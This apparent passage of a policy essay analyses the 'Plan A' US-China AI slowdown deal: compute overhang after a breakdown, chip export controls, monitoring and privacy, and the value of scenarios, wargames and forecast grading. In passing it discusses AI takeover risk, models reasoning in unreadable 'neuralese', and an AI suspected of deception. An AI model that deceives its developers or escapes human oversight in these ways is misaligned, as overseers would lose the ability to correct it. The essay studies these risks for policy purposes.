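The later figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the slower years, which would make the 2040 explosion last from five hours to a day and a half. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would last about three weeks.

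One reader of Davidson's essay objected that some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. The next table shows what happens if part of the original year is spent on such waiting and extra compute speeds up only the rest.

| Share of the year that compute cannot shorten | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
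| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |

Even a small fixed share rules out an explosion in a single day, which could give inspectors time to notice and respond. The AI Futures Project's factor of five may already allow for some waiting, since ten times the compute gives less than ten times the speed. But nobody knows whether the same factor would hold across a 10,000-fold increase. A cheat could also run some of the slow experiments in advance under a legal pretext.

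Davidson raised the overhang when he commented on a draft of Plan A. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the solution is to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. That would reverse only the growth in compute, since a defector could still use the banned methods that companies had published.

One reviewer of Plan A replied differently, arguing that the danger depends on both the speed of the explosion and how well people understand alignment when it begins. That understanding should improve while the deal lasts. If so, the most dangerous time for a breakdown might be around 2033, after compute has grown 100-fold but researchers have had only three extra years.

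### How the baseline changes the verdict on the overhang

Davidson notes that the overhang matters little to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction. It matters a lot to someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, because the deal could then create the danger it was meant to avert.

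Suppose, for illustration, that the deal halves the risk of catastrophe if it holds, but raises the risk to 95 per cent if it breaks down. Let R be the risk without a deal and b the chance of a breakdown. The deal reduces the overall risk if (1 − b)R/2 + 0.95b is less than R.

| Risk without a deal | The deal helps if the chance of a breakdown is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% |

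In the earlier example, a deal with a 5 per cent annual chance of collapse had about a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. On these figures, only the most pessimistic of the three people should sign it. If the annual chance were 1 per cent, the person in the middle row should sign too. TheZvi accepts the general point and says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

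The amount of compute attributable to the deal also depends on when superintelligence would arrive without it. In the scenario, that would be around 2030 if nobody slowed down, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects it sooner. Against that baseline, all compute built after 2030 adds to the overhang. But if superintelligence were not going to arrive until the late 2030s, companies would have built many of the same chips anyway. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. If that rate held from 2030, compute would be about 3,300 times greater by 2040 without any deal, compared with 10,000 times under Plan A.

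Growth without a deal might well be slower than that. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's duration. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as current trends imply. The slower growth would have been without a deal, the more of the overhang is due to the deal.

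### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments would ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less spare compute if the deal collapsed. He also thinks it would be easier to reverse. If software turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more chips, whereas a government that had allowed more chips first would have to destroy enormously valuable property to change course.

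Davidson accepts two serious drawbacks. Developers with plenty of compute can use massive models that reason in words people can read, but with less compute they would have to rely sooner on "neuralese", reasoning in numbers that people can't follow. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. He would favour algorithms that work only on a very large scale, and would design the best software to run badly on the chips a secret project was likely to have.

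Leaks matter because a secret project's old chips become more useful as methods improve. An older estimate from the American think tank CNAS is that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. Some of that fall comes from better hardware, which a freeze would stop, but the rest would continue. A freeze on chips would therefore let a software overhang build up, just as Plan A allows a hardware overhang.

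A commenter on Forethought's essay thought a software-led approach would be worse than Plan A, because somebody might discover a method that learns from far less data. The commenter also said that large amounts of compute are relatively easy to regulate, while the US and China would have to argue over which research to permit. The AI Futures Project relies on chips because algorithms leak, but it says that a version of Plan A that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce. It would like somebody to work out such a version in the same detail.

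### Chip export controls as a real test

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, so China has had four years to respond. These restrictions offer more real evidence of second-order effects than any other measure in this debate.

The first effect of the controls was to leave Chinese developers with less compute. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had received less training compute. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. The controls can't explain all of the eight-month American lead that 1a3orn estimates in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, since American companies also have much more money.

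China's replies took several forms:

- **Making chips at home.** Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the machine needed to print the most advanced chips, though it had not yet produced a working one.
- **Using fewer chips.** DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first controls.
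- **Smuggling.** Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with about 140,000 most likely.
- **Copying model outputs.** Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, from which they could train their own.
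- **Retaliation.** In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Each side suspended its new rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

Supporters of the controls can argue that each of these responses is a poor substitute for buying chips. Smuggled chips are expensive and hard to maintain, and a company that learns from a rival's outputs will usually remain behind that rival. Efficiency gains may only partly make up for the lost chips. If the controls cut a company's chips to a fifth and the pressure makes its methods one and a half times as efficient, it still has only 30 per cent of the effective compute it would have had. American companies can also adopt any method the company publishes.

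Opponents can reply that the controls may set China back only temporarily and could leave it with a permanent new industry. Nvidia loses customers whose money would have paid for research, and Chinese programmers learn to write for Huawei's chips. The controls also make copying more attractive, because a company with few chips gains more from a shortcut. The dispute over rare earths showed that China could retaliate strongly enough to make Washington hold back.

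The two arguments may both be right, but over different periods. Suppose the controls immediately cut China's compute to 40 per cent of what it would have been, but lead China to multiply its compute by 2.5 each year instead of by 2. China would catch up with its uncontrolled path after about four years, because 0.4 × (2.5/2)⁴ is close to 1, and then overtake it. On these invented figures, the strategic judgment depends partly on the technical forecast, because someone who expects the decisive period to come within three years should support the controls, while someone who expects it in ten should worry about them.

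The choice of baseline matters as well:

| What the controls are compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted sales, with little Chinese effort to make chips | The controls caused both the shortage and much of the new industry. |
| Unrestricted sales, with China building its industry anyway | The controls caused the shortage, but the industry doesn't count against them. |
| Strict controls that never changed | The actual controls look leaky, and gave companies time to stock up and find ways round them. |

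The second row deserves some weight because China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. But it is hard to tell how much the controls sped up the industry's growth. The US banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after which the Chinese government discouraged its own companies from buying the chip. No policy stayed in place long enough for researchers to measure its effect.

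### Who would live under the monitoring

The controls have also led to rules for tracking chips inside friendly supply chains. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists the conditions that the Trump administration set in January 2026 for selling some chips to China. Chip makers had to identify their customers, check on their customers' customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm how powerful they were. Alexander says these rules go a substantial part of the way towards those in Plan A.

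Plan A's registration and inspection rules would affect many companies that aren't trying to build superintelligence. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

Alexander compares the rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Their makers register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale, but few people would call the result a police state. He expects chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. He estimates that the industry would go from about average regulation to heavier regulation than 95 per cent of American industries.

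Plan A also considers whether people would get around a rule on specialised chips by switching to ordinary computers. It says that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which is too many to assemble in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might have to tax the devices or require them to use chips that can't train AI.

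The comparison with medicines works well for tracking chips but less well for monitoring what the chips do, because an inspector at a Xanax factory doesn't learn what patients tell their doctors. 1a3orn objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to the text passing through data centres when people would be using AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns.

Plan A offers some privacy through zero data retention, meaning the company doesn't keep a customer's questions or the answers. 1a3orn points out that this covers little of the world's compute. The plan allows 100,000 H100-equivalents to run with full zero data retention, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version and 100 billion with none. If companies used every allowance in full, 99.9 per cent of the compute would have no such protection. A government could also drop the privacy rules without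 breaking the rest of the deal, since neither side threatens to destroy anything if the other reads its own citizens' conversations.

### Whether governments would gain new powers

The AI Futures Project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that governments already have this power. It says the American government can see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the proposed network taps would let the public and other countries see it too. Alexander makes a similar point with a case from February 2026. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated months earlier whether to tell the police how the shooter was using ChatGPT.

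But a power that exists in principle may still be difficult to use. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay noted that the American government currently has to compel a company to hand over conversations, and must have good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. The company can refuse, go to court or tell its customers. With permanent access to the hardware, officials could skip those steps. Whether Plan A adds to state power therefore depends on who controls the monitoring devices and what they can read. Devices that measured only how a data centre used its chips would be much less of a threat than ones that copied the text of conversations.

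In reply to 1a3orn, Kokotajlo argues that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D than under Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. He thinks a full halt is the only alternative that could plausibly be less frightening. Plan A would greatly expand monitoring compared with today, but it might leave people with more privacy than they would have if one company or government won the race. 1a3orn can accept both comparisons and still object, because a worse alternative doesn't justify leaving out a safeguard that Plan A could include.

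Plan A also bans the training of new open-weight models, which people can run on machines that no government monitors. Alexander considers this a real drawback. Companies would have to publish their algorithms instead, so that others with enough compute could build a similar model, but he worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the publication requirement. 1a3orn compares open models with strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, because its users don't stand out and anyone can switch to it later. Kokotajlo says that Plan A would still work "OK" without the ban and with much wider use of zero data retention. If so, those changes could remove much of the objection.

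The governments might not keep the safeguards, which is a harder problem. A reader in the same discussion argues that every plan for spreading power has a variant that differs only in giving more power to whoever carries it out. China and the American government, for example, might each prefer Plan A without zero data retention. Algorism likewise identifies people's conduct, rather than the technology, as Plan A's weakest link. One remedy would be to give a third party something to lose if privacy fails. European governments that used the same data centres for their own secrets would have a strong motive to check that nobody was copying the traffic.

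### What China and other countries would gain

Plan A deliberately spreads AI beyond the two or three companies now leading it. Alexander reports that Plan A forecasts about ten companies in three to six countries with at least a quarter as much compute as the leader by 2035. This would make it hard for any chief executive or president to dominate the rest. In Davidson's terms, it also means that more projects could set off a very fast intelligence explosion. If each project had a 1 per cent chance of secretly trying in any year, the chance of at least one attempt over five years would be 14 per cent with three projects and 39 per cent with ten.

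China would gain the most relative to the United States. Its share of the world's compute would more than double while America's more than halved, and it would be able to read every American algorithm. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, Davidson thinks China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. If both sides destroyed them, China would lose the compute share it had gained but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. It might then use its industrial strength to rebuild faster than the United States. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, though he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

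His worry is greatest if America would otherwise keep its lead. If China is going to catch up anyway, which 1a3orn considers possible, the deal gives away an advantage that America was about to lose. If the alternative is an AI that nobody controls, which country was ahead matters much less.

Davidson would like a version of the plan that stays closer to the present balance of power. But the larger share that the plan gives China is also one of China's main reasons to sign. In the earlier bargaining example, China would accept no less than 21 out of 100, even when both sides thought it would probably lose the race. An agreement that held China to its pre-deal 8 per cent of the world's compute, and to less than a tenth of the two countries' combined total, might never come into force, even though its terms would preserve the American lead.

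## How far written scenarios, games and track records can test a strategy

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story with dates, quantities of compute and named countries, which allowed Davidson to calculate what a breakdown in 2033 or 2040 would look like. A two-page call for the United States and China to slow down together would not have given him the details he needed. The project wants other people to write their proposals as detailed stories too. But a detailed story can also make a weak strategy look convincing, so it matters how well stories, games and past forecasts work as tests.

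### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. If an actor passes up an obvious gain, the writer needs to explain why. If no plausible story can be written, the proposal has a serious problem. Writing one is only a minimum requirement and doesn't show that the proposal should be adopted.

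The project expects the exercise to expose six kinds of weakness:

| Weakness | Example of a proposal | What the author discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Empty appeals to values, or "applause lights" | Many nations should develop AGI together, democratically. | The author may not know who would decide what. |
| Bad analogies | Governments should retrain displaced workers, as they did after earlier waves of automation. | AGI can also do the jobs that people retrain for. |
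| Unexamined consequences | The United States should beat China to AGI. | The author has to answer Gwern's question about what happens next. |
| Optimistic assumptions | The leading countries should sign a safety agreement. | Some of them will look for ways to break out of it. |
| Inconsistencies | The United States and China should pause before AI outperforms the best programmers. | Much of the technology for verifying the pause doesn't exist yet. |
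| Missing what matters most | Courts should hold AI companies liable for harm. | Liability hardly helps a company that suspects its AI of deception and has a rival two months behind. |

The fifth example comes from the project's own work on Plan A. When the team realised they had scheduled a pause nobody could verify, they added an earlier crash programme, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", and changed what they want governments to do now. This is good evidence that writing a story can improve a plan, though it is a single case reported by people who promote the method.

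Liability fails in the sixth example partly because of the story chosen. Someone who mainly fears criminals using AI would write a story in which courts still matter, and liability might work well there. The project accepts this and says the two sides can then argue about which story is more plausible. For a modest measure, it suggests finding a story in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how far that story departs from the most likely future.

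A reader objected that the equilibrium question is useless for leaders like Trump, whose tariffs and export policies seem to follow his ego or whims more than any national interest. Under the project's rule, actors may fail to do what serves them best, but an author should explain why. The rule is sensible, but an author could still make any story work by blaming a leader's whims whenever the incentives don't fit the story.

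Authors also tend to overlook the flaws in their own stories. The AI Futures Project worked on Plan A for about a year, but outsiders still found that the injured side might not want to destroy the other's data centres, and that the plan had no procedure for settling disputes. The story's detail helped critics find these gaps. A proposal therefore needs a second story by someone who wants the proposal to fail.

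The project admits four drawbacks. Readers may argue about details that don't matter, because a story can't easily show which events are likely or essential. Officials may not have time to read it. The author may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts the story skips. The project thinks the biggest risk may be becoming attached to one future, when even the best guess is unlikely to come true.

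One remedy is to start with several futures. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, describes five. In one, businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors stop paying for ever-larger training centres. A policy that helps in all five is more robust than one tested against a single story, but the future may not resemble any of them.

### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, advised the project on Plan A but disagrees with parts of the published version, according to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 81* (2026). In his essay *Selective Optimism*, he describes the plan as an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which the authors included for realism. For example, humanity hands control to AI systems in 2040 in the plan, which might be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good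 outcomes, or one they thought people could be persuaded to aim for.

This ambiguity affects how much the story can prove. The authors apply their equilibrium question to China but not to the American government, which they assume will choose well. If the story goes well, that is some evidence that the plan could cope with Chinese self-interest, but not that it could cope with an American president who wanted to use the monitoring system against opponents.

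TheZvi replies that any story has to choose one path and combine hopes with realism, and that having no scenarios would be far worse. He also rejects Ngo's suggestion to leave out the dates, because critics would then complain that they were missing. The supplement that separates aspirations from predictions addresses part of Ngo's complaint, but only for people who open it. TheZvi expects most people to know the plan from a few sentences. The authors could have marked each event in the main text as a goal, a prediction or an illustration.

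Scott Alexander gives another defence in *Introducing Plan A*, saying that Kokotajlo sees the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. Anyone who proposes banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, should be able to say where that leads and whether the result is at least as good. Plan A can serve this purpose even if it never happens, provided that critics make the same assumptions about both plans, such as how wise the leaders are.

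A story may also be biased towards events that people can follow. The review *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) calls the plan halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and expects it to describe a world that is easier for humans to understand than the real one will be. Presidents who bargain and shout at each other are easier to write about than millions of AI systems making decisions faster than anyone can read them. If those AI decisions will matter more, the plan's political scenes may be testing the strategy against the wrong events.

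### Why detail can mislead

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true. Suppose the United States and China have a 15 per cent chance of agreeing to a slowdown, a 40 per cent chance of signing in 2029 if they agree, and a 20 per cent chance of putting data centres in Canada and Mongolia if they sign then. The chance of all three is 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 1.2 per cent.

People often judge a detailed version of a scenario to be more likely than a simpler one, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and the average answer was 0.14 per cent (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended,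 and their average was 0.47 per cent. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension.

Picturing an event also makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher. The AI Futures Project mentions this tendency, called the simulation heuristic, in a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny.

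Writing more scenarios doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through several possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. As the experts divided these into more detailed stories, they found too many plausible, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes totalled well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. A reader can guard against this by giving every scenario a probability, including one for "something else", and adjusting the numbers until they total 100 per cent.

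In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland answered the objection that a detailed scenario is unlikely to come true. He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. A vaguer story would be more likely to be true, but he thinks a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. TheZvi adds that the real future will also include some unlikely events. Both are right that nobody should reject a strategy just because its exact story is improbable.

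The objection is much stronger if the strategy needs every part of the scenario to come true. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 11 per cent. If any seven are enough, the chance rises to 88 per cent. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted by TheZvi, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right in Plan A, then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is.

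Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, thinks Plan A is closer to the second case. He says it would still be good if governments carried it out partially or badly, because verification and transparency achieve a lot on their own. Davidson's work on spare compute is a reason to doubt this, since a half-finished deal might be worse than none. Applying the negation test to one event at a time would show which events the strategy needs.

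### What role-play can predict

A scenario's author has to guess what every actor will do. Kesten Green tested ways of making such guesses in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), using six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between American football players and team owners. Participants read a description and chose the outcome from a short list. Some relied on their own judgement, 21 game theorists applied their expertise, and others role-played the conflict. Green treated the decision the role-players reached as their forecast.

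Green and Armstrong later tested a simpler method in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked students and more experienced postgraduates at a naval school to think carefully about what each side in nine conflicts would do, without acting out the roles.

| Study | Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Unaided judgement | 28% |
| 2002 | Game theorists | 37% |
| 2002 | Role-play | 64% |
| 2011 | Guessing | 28% |
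| 2011 | Students thinking about each side's position | 33% |
| 2011 | Naval postgraduates doing the same | 31% |
| 2011 | Groups acting out the conflict | 60% |

A writer working alone can find missed objections to a proposal by retelling it from the rival's side or working out the rival's best reply. But people who did something similar in these experiments predicted the outcome only a little better than chance, so a writer who has imagined how Chinese leaders would respond should not be too confident of having got it right.

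The advantage of role-play may be smaller than it looks. Each role-play forecast in the 2002 study took about six people, so some of the improvement may have come from combining several people's ideas. The conflicts were also about fairly familiar things, such as pay, whereas nobody has negotiated over superintelligence. The researchers supplied a list of possible outcomes too, but in a real conflict the outcome may be one that nobody has listed. Even with these advantages, the role-players were wrong more than a third of the time.

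### What AI games can and cannot show

Several groups have run role-plays about AI. In Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and companies that are developing increasingly powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, and emphasises how destabilising races were and how much depended on cooperation between rivals. RAND has run exercises in which players act as senior American officials during an AI crisis. In its *Robot Insurgency* scenario (2025), the players face damaging cyberattacks and have to decide how to respond without knowing who or what is responsible.

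The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises before publishing. Manuel's *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like* quotes the team as saying that wargames helped inform the scenario. The AI Futures Project says its exercise produces stories that are roughly in equilibrium, because each player follows the incentives of a role. This makes it harder for an author to assume that a rival will cooperate. But because the games helped shape *AI 2027*, similar results from later games with the same rules aren't independent evidence for the story.

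Games are a good way to find moves that a plan's author didn't consider. They can also show that officials don't know who has the authority to shut down a data centre, or that two teams understand the same warning differently. One game is enough to reveal such a problem, even if the rest of the game was unrealistic.

It is much harder to learn how likely something is. If an event never happens in 43 independent games, its chance of happening in the next one is probably below about 7 per cent (3/43). But that estimate applies only to the game, where the organisers decide how the technology works. Abecassis never saw sabotage halt AI development, but that might have changed if a facilitator had ruled that a cyberattack delayed development by two years instead of two months. His observation that players often chose sabotage is better evidence, because the players made that decision themselves.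 However, when Americans play Chinese leaders, their choices mainly reflect what Americans expect those leaders to do.

Organisers could learn more by running the same game many times and changing one thing. For example, half the groups, chosen at random, might play with inspectors in the data centres and the other half without. The results could show whether inspections make players less likely to attack, though not how likely war is. Running separate versions with Chinese and American players would show whether the answer depends on who is playing.

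### Whether structured techniques improve judgement

Intelligence agencies use structured techniques partly to correct the errors that Tversky and Kahneman found. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). They trained half of a group of 50 analysts in the technique, then gave all 50 a problem with a known correct answer. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate than the others.

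Simple arithmetic worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged the analysts' answers, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. Any group judging several AI scenarios could do the same in a few minutes, although averaging won't correct an error that everyone shares.

Training can also improve forecasts. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on a four-year forecasting tournament in which randomly chosen participants received an hour or less of training, on matters such as checking how often similar events had happened before. They scored 6 to 11 per cent better on accuracy than untrained participants. The result is relevant because the questions were about world politics, but most of them were settled within months. A question about how China would respond to superintelligence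 also has no comparable history to check.

The pre-mortem is closer to the tests that suit a long-form forecast. Planners imagine that their plan has failed, then explain why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010) that the exercise reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if planners are usually overconfident, but the study didn't show that the exercise led to better plans. None of these studies tested assumption-based planning or the key assumptions check, so the case for those methods still rests mainly on examples of assumptions that people have uncovered with them.

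### Who has graded the forecasts

Some of the predictions in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* can now be checked. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For *Situational Awareness*, Philipp Dubach, an independent blogger, published grades in May 2026 and updated them in August. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) relied on the AI model Claude for the substantive analysis and on Gemini to criticise it. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) is by someone who runs a website of such grades and also used AI to gather the evidence.

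| Grading | Technical and economic predictions | Political and strategic predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace | Leading American companies 0–2 months apart instead of 3–9 |
| Harris, March 2026 | Infrastructure and algorithms ahead of the forecast, and test scores broadly as expected | Government response behind the forecast, and competition with China more intense, as predicted |
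| *A Two-Year Scorecard*, June 2026 | Abilities, scaling and investment on track, but open models wrongly expected to fade | Government AGI project still undecided |
| Dubach, May to August 2026 | Most had come true or had good support | Most were unfulfilled or had gone the other way |

None of these graders was a neutral panel working to criteria set before the forecasts appeared. The self-grading deserves some credit for reporting a slower pace than predicted. But even a numerical grade depends on how the grader combines the results. The 65 per cent figure averages categories of prediction, while the median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent. The project prefers the 65 per cent figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the final climb to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029; at 84 per cent, from about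 May 2027 to mid-2028.

Political predictions are harder to grade than predictions about test scores because forecasters rarely define what would count as success. Harris's evaluation says Aschenbrenner was right that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. In the comments, one reader saw no evidence of an arms race, and another pointed out that Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. They were looking at much the same facts. Aventine says *AI 2027* described a national security panic that resembles the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 "if you squint".

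Claims about alignment have the same problem. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that the grading is rigorous for test scores and revenue, but that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Forecasts of what a lead is worth, or whether a slowdown would help, depend on such claims.

### Whether technical success earns strategic trust

Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with some impressive technical predictions. Four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Aschenbrenner described the value of letting models think for much longer about a problem. He also expected, before most of the industry did, that electricity would limit data centre construction. His record on political predictions is much weaker. By May 2026 the leading companies had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed to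 build AGI, and Washington had loosened its export controls.

Dubach's original post counted eight confirmed technical predictions and eight false political ones. The updated version drops the count and calls the political verdict provisional, because some of the deadlines are in 2027 or later. This caution was justified, since the American rule of November 2026 against Chinese use of advanced chips in other countries moved export policy back towards what Aschenbrenner had expected.

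Dubach's explanation for the difference is that spending on chips and the performance of models have followed fairly steady trends, which a forecaster can extend, while elections, changes of leader and alliances don't follow such trends. If he is right, a good technical record is mainly evidence that someone can read trends, which is a different skill from predicting what a frightened government will do.

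An invented example shows how much one record should affect trust in the other. Suppose a forecaster has an 80 per cent chance of building a strong record in a subject if they are good at it, and a 20 per cent chance if they aren't.

| What the forecaster is good at | Before any record | After a strong technical record | After a weak political record as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and politics | 20% | 29% | 9% |
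| Technology only | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| Neither | 40% | 14% | 18% |

A strong technical record raises the chance that the forecaster understands politics from 20 to 29 per cent, but a weak political record then lowers it to 9 per cent. TheZvi recommends taking Plan A seriously partly because of its authors' records, noting that Greenblatt came second of 413 entries in a 2025 contest on forecasting AI. That result is a good reason to listen to Greenblatt on AI progress, but a much weaker reason to accept his view of what the Chinese government would sign.

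In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip sales to China. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* notes that he foresaw the restrictions but dated them to 2024, two years later than they happened. *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. The chip prediction is evidence of strategic foresight, since few people expected such controls in 2021. But it is only one prediction, and a two-year error could ruin a strategy that depends on a lead of a few months.

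*AI 2027* made few political predictions for 2025, so its first grading hardly tests its strategic story. Its more important political predictions are for later years. In the scenario, China's leaders commit to a national AI effort in mid-2026 and start to pool Chinese companies' compute. As of November 2026, there was no public sign of this. If events are moving at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the move might just be late, but a grader who always allows for such delays can never mark a political prediction as wrong.

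Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, wonders whether Plan A's weak economics should reduce trust in its policy advice. He cites the legal principle that a jury may disregard all of a witness's evidence if the witness lied about one thing. That principle suits lies better than honest mistakes, because someone who lies once may do so again. A mistaken growth rate should reduce trust only in the parts of the plan that depend on growth.

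A total score can also hide the most important error. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines was close on how much companies would spend and how fast hardware would improve. But according to a retrospective quoted in the same reader discussion of the *AI 2027* grades, she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the true figure was about 200 per cent, an error large enough to make the whole estimate wrong.

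*A Two-Year Scorecard* argues that the failed prediction about open models plays a similar part in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade, so that only American companies would have the best methods. Instead, the scorecard put leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's open one, three to six months behind the best closed ones in June 2026. If so, guarding the laboratories gives the United States some time but doesn't deny China the technology. One commenter replied that the open models were still far enough behind for the lead to matter. Both views depend on how much a country can do with a few months, which the scorecard doesn't grade. The scorecard also acknowledges that this kind of grading favours concrete, numerical claims over strategic ones that may matter more.

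We also can't grade a recommendation by whether governments followed it. The testable part of a strategy is its predictions about how others would respond, for example that China would retaliate against one US policy but negotiate in response to another.

Forecasters could make more of these claims about ordinary events and give each a probability. When Washington announced its chip rule in November 2026, supporters and opponents of export controls could each have estimated the chance that Beijing would restrict rare earths within six months, or approve more purchases of Nvidia's H200. Once twenty such questions had been resolved, it would be clearer which side's account of China deserved more trust.

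AI systems could help produce these estimates cheaply. Aventine reports that AIs came third, eighth and tenth among more than 1,200 contestants in a forecasting tournament that ended in May 2026. But those contests use questions that will soon be settled, on subjects such as elections and attacks, so it would be as hard to show that a winning AI's skill extends to a crisis over superintelligence as it is to show that Aschenbrenner's does.
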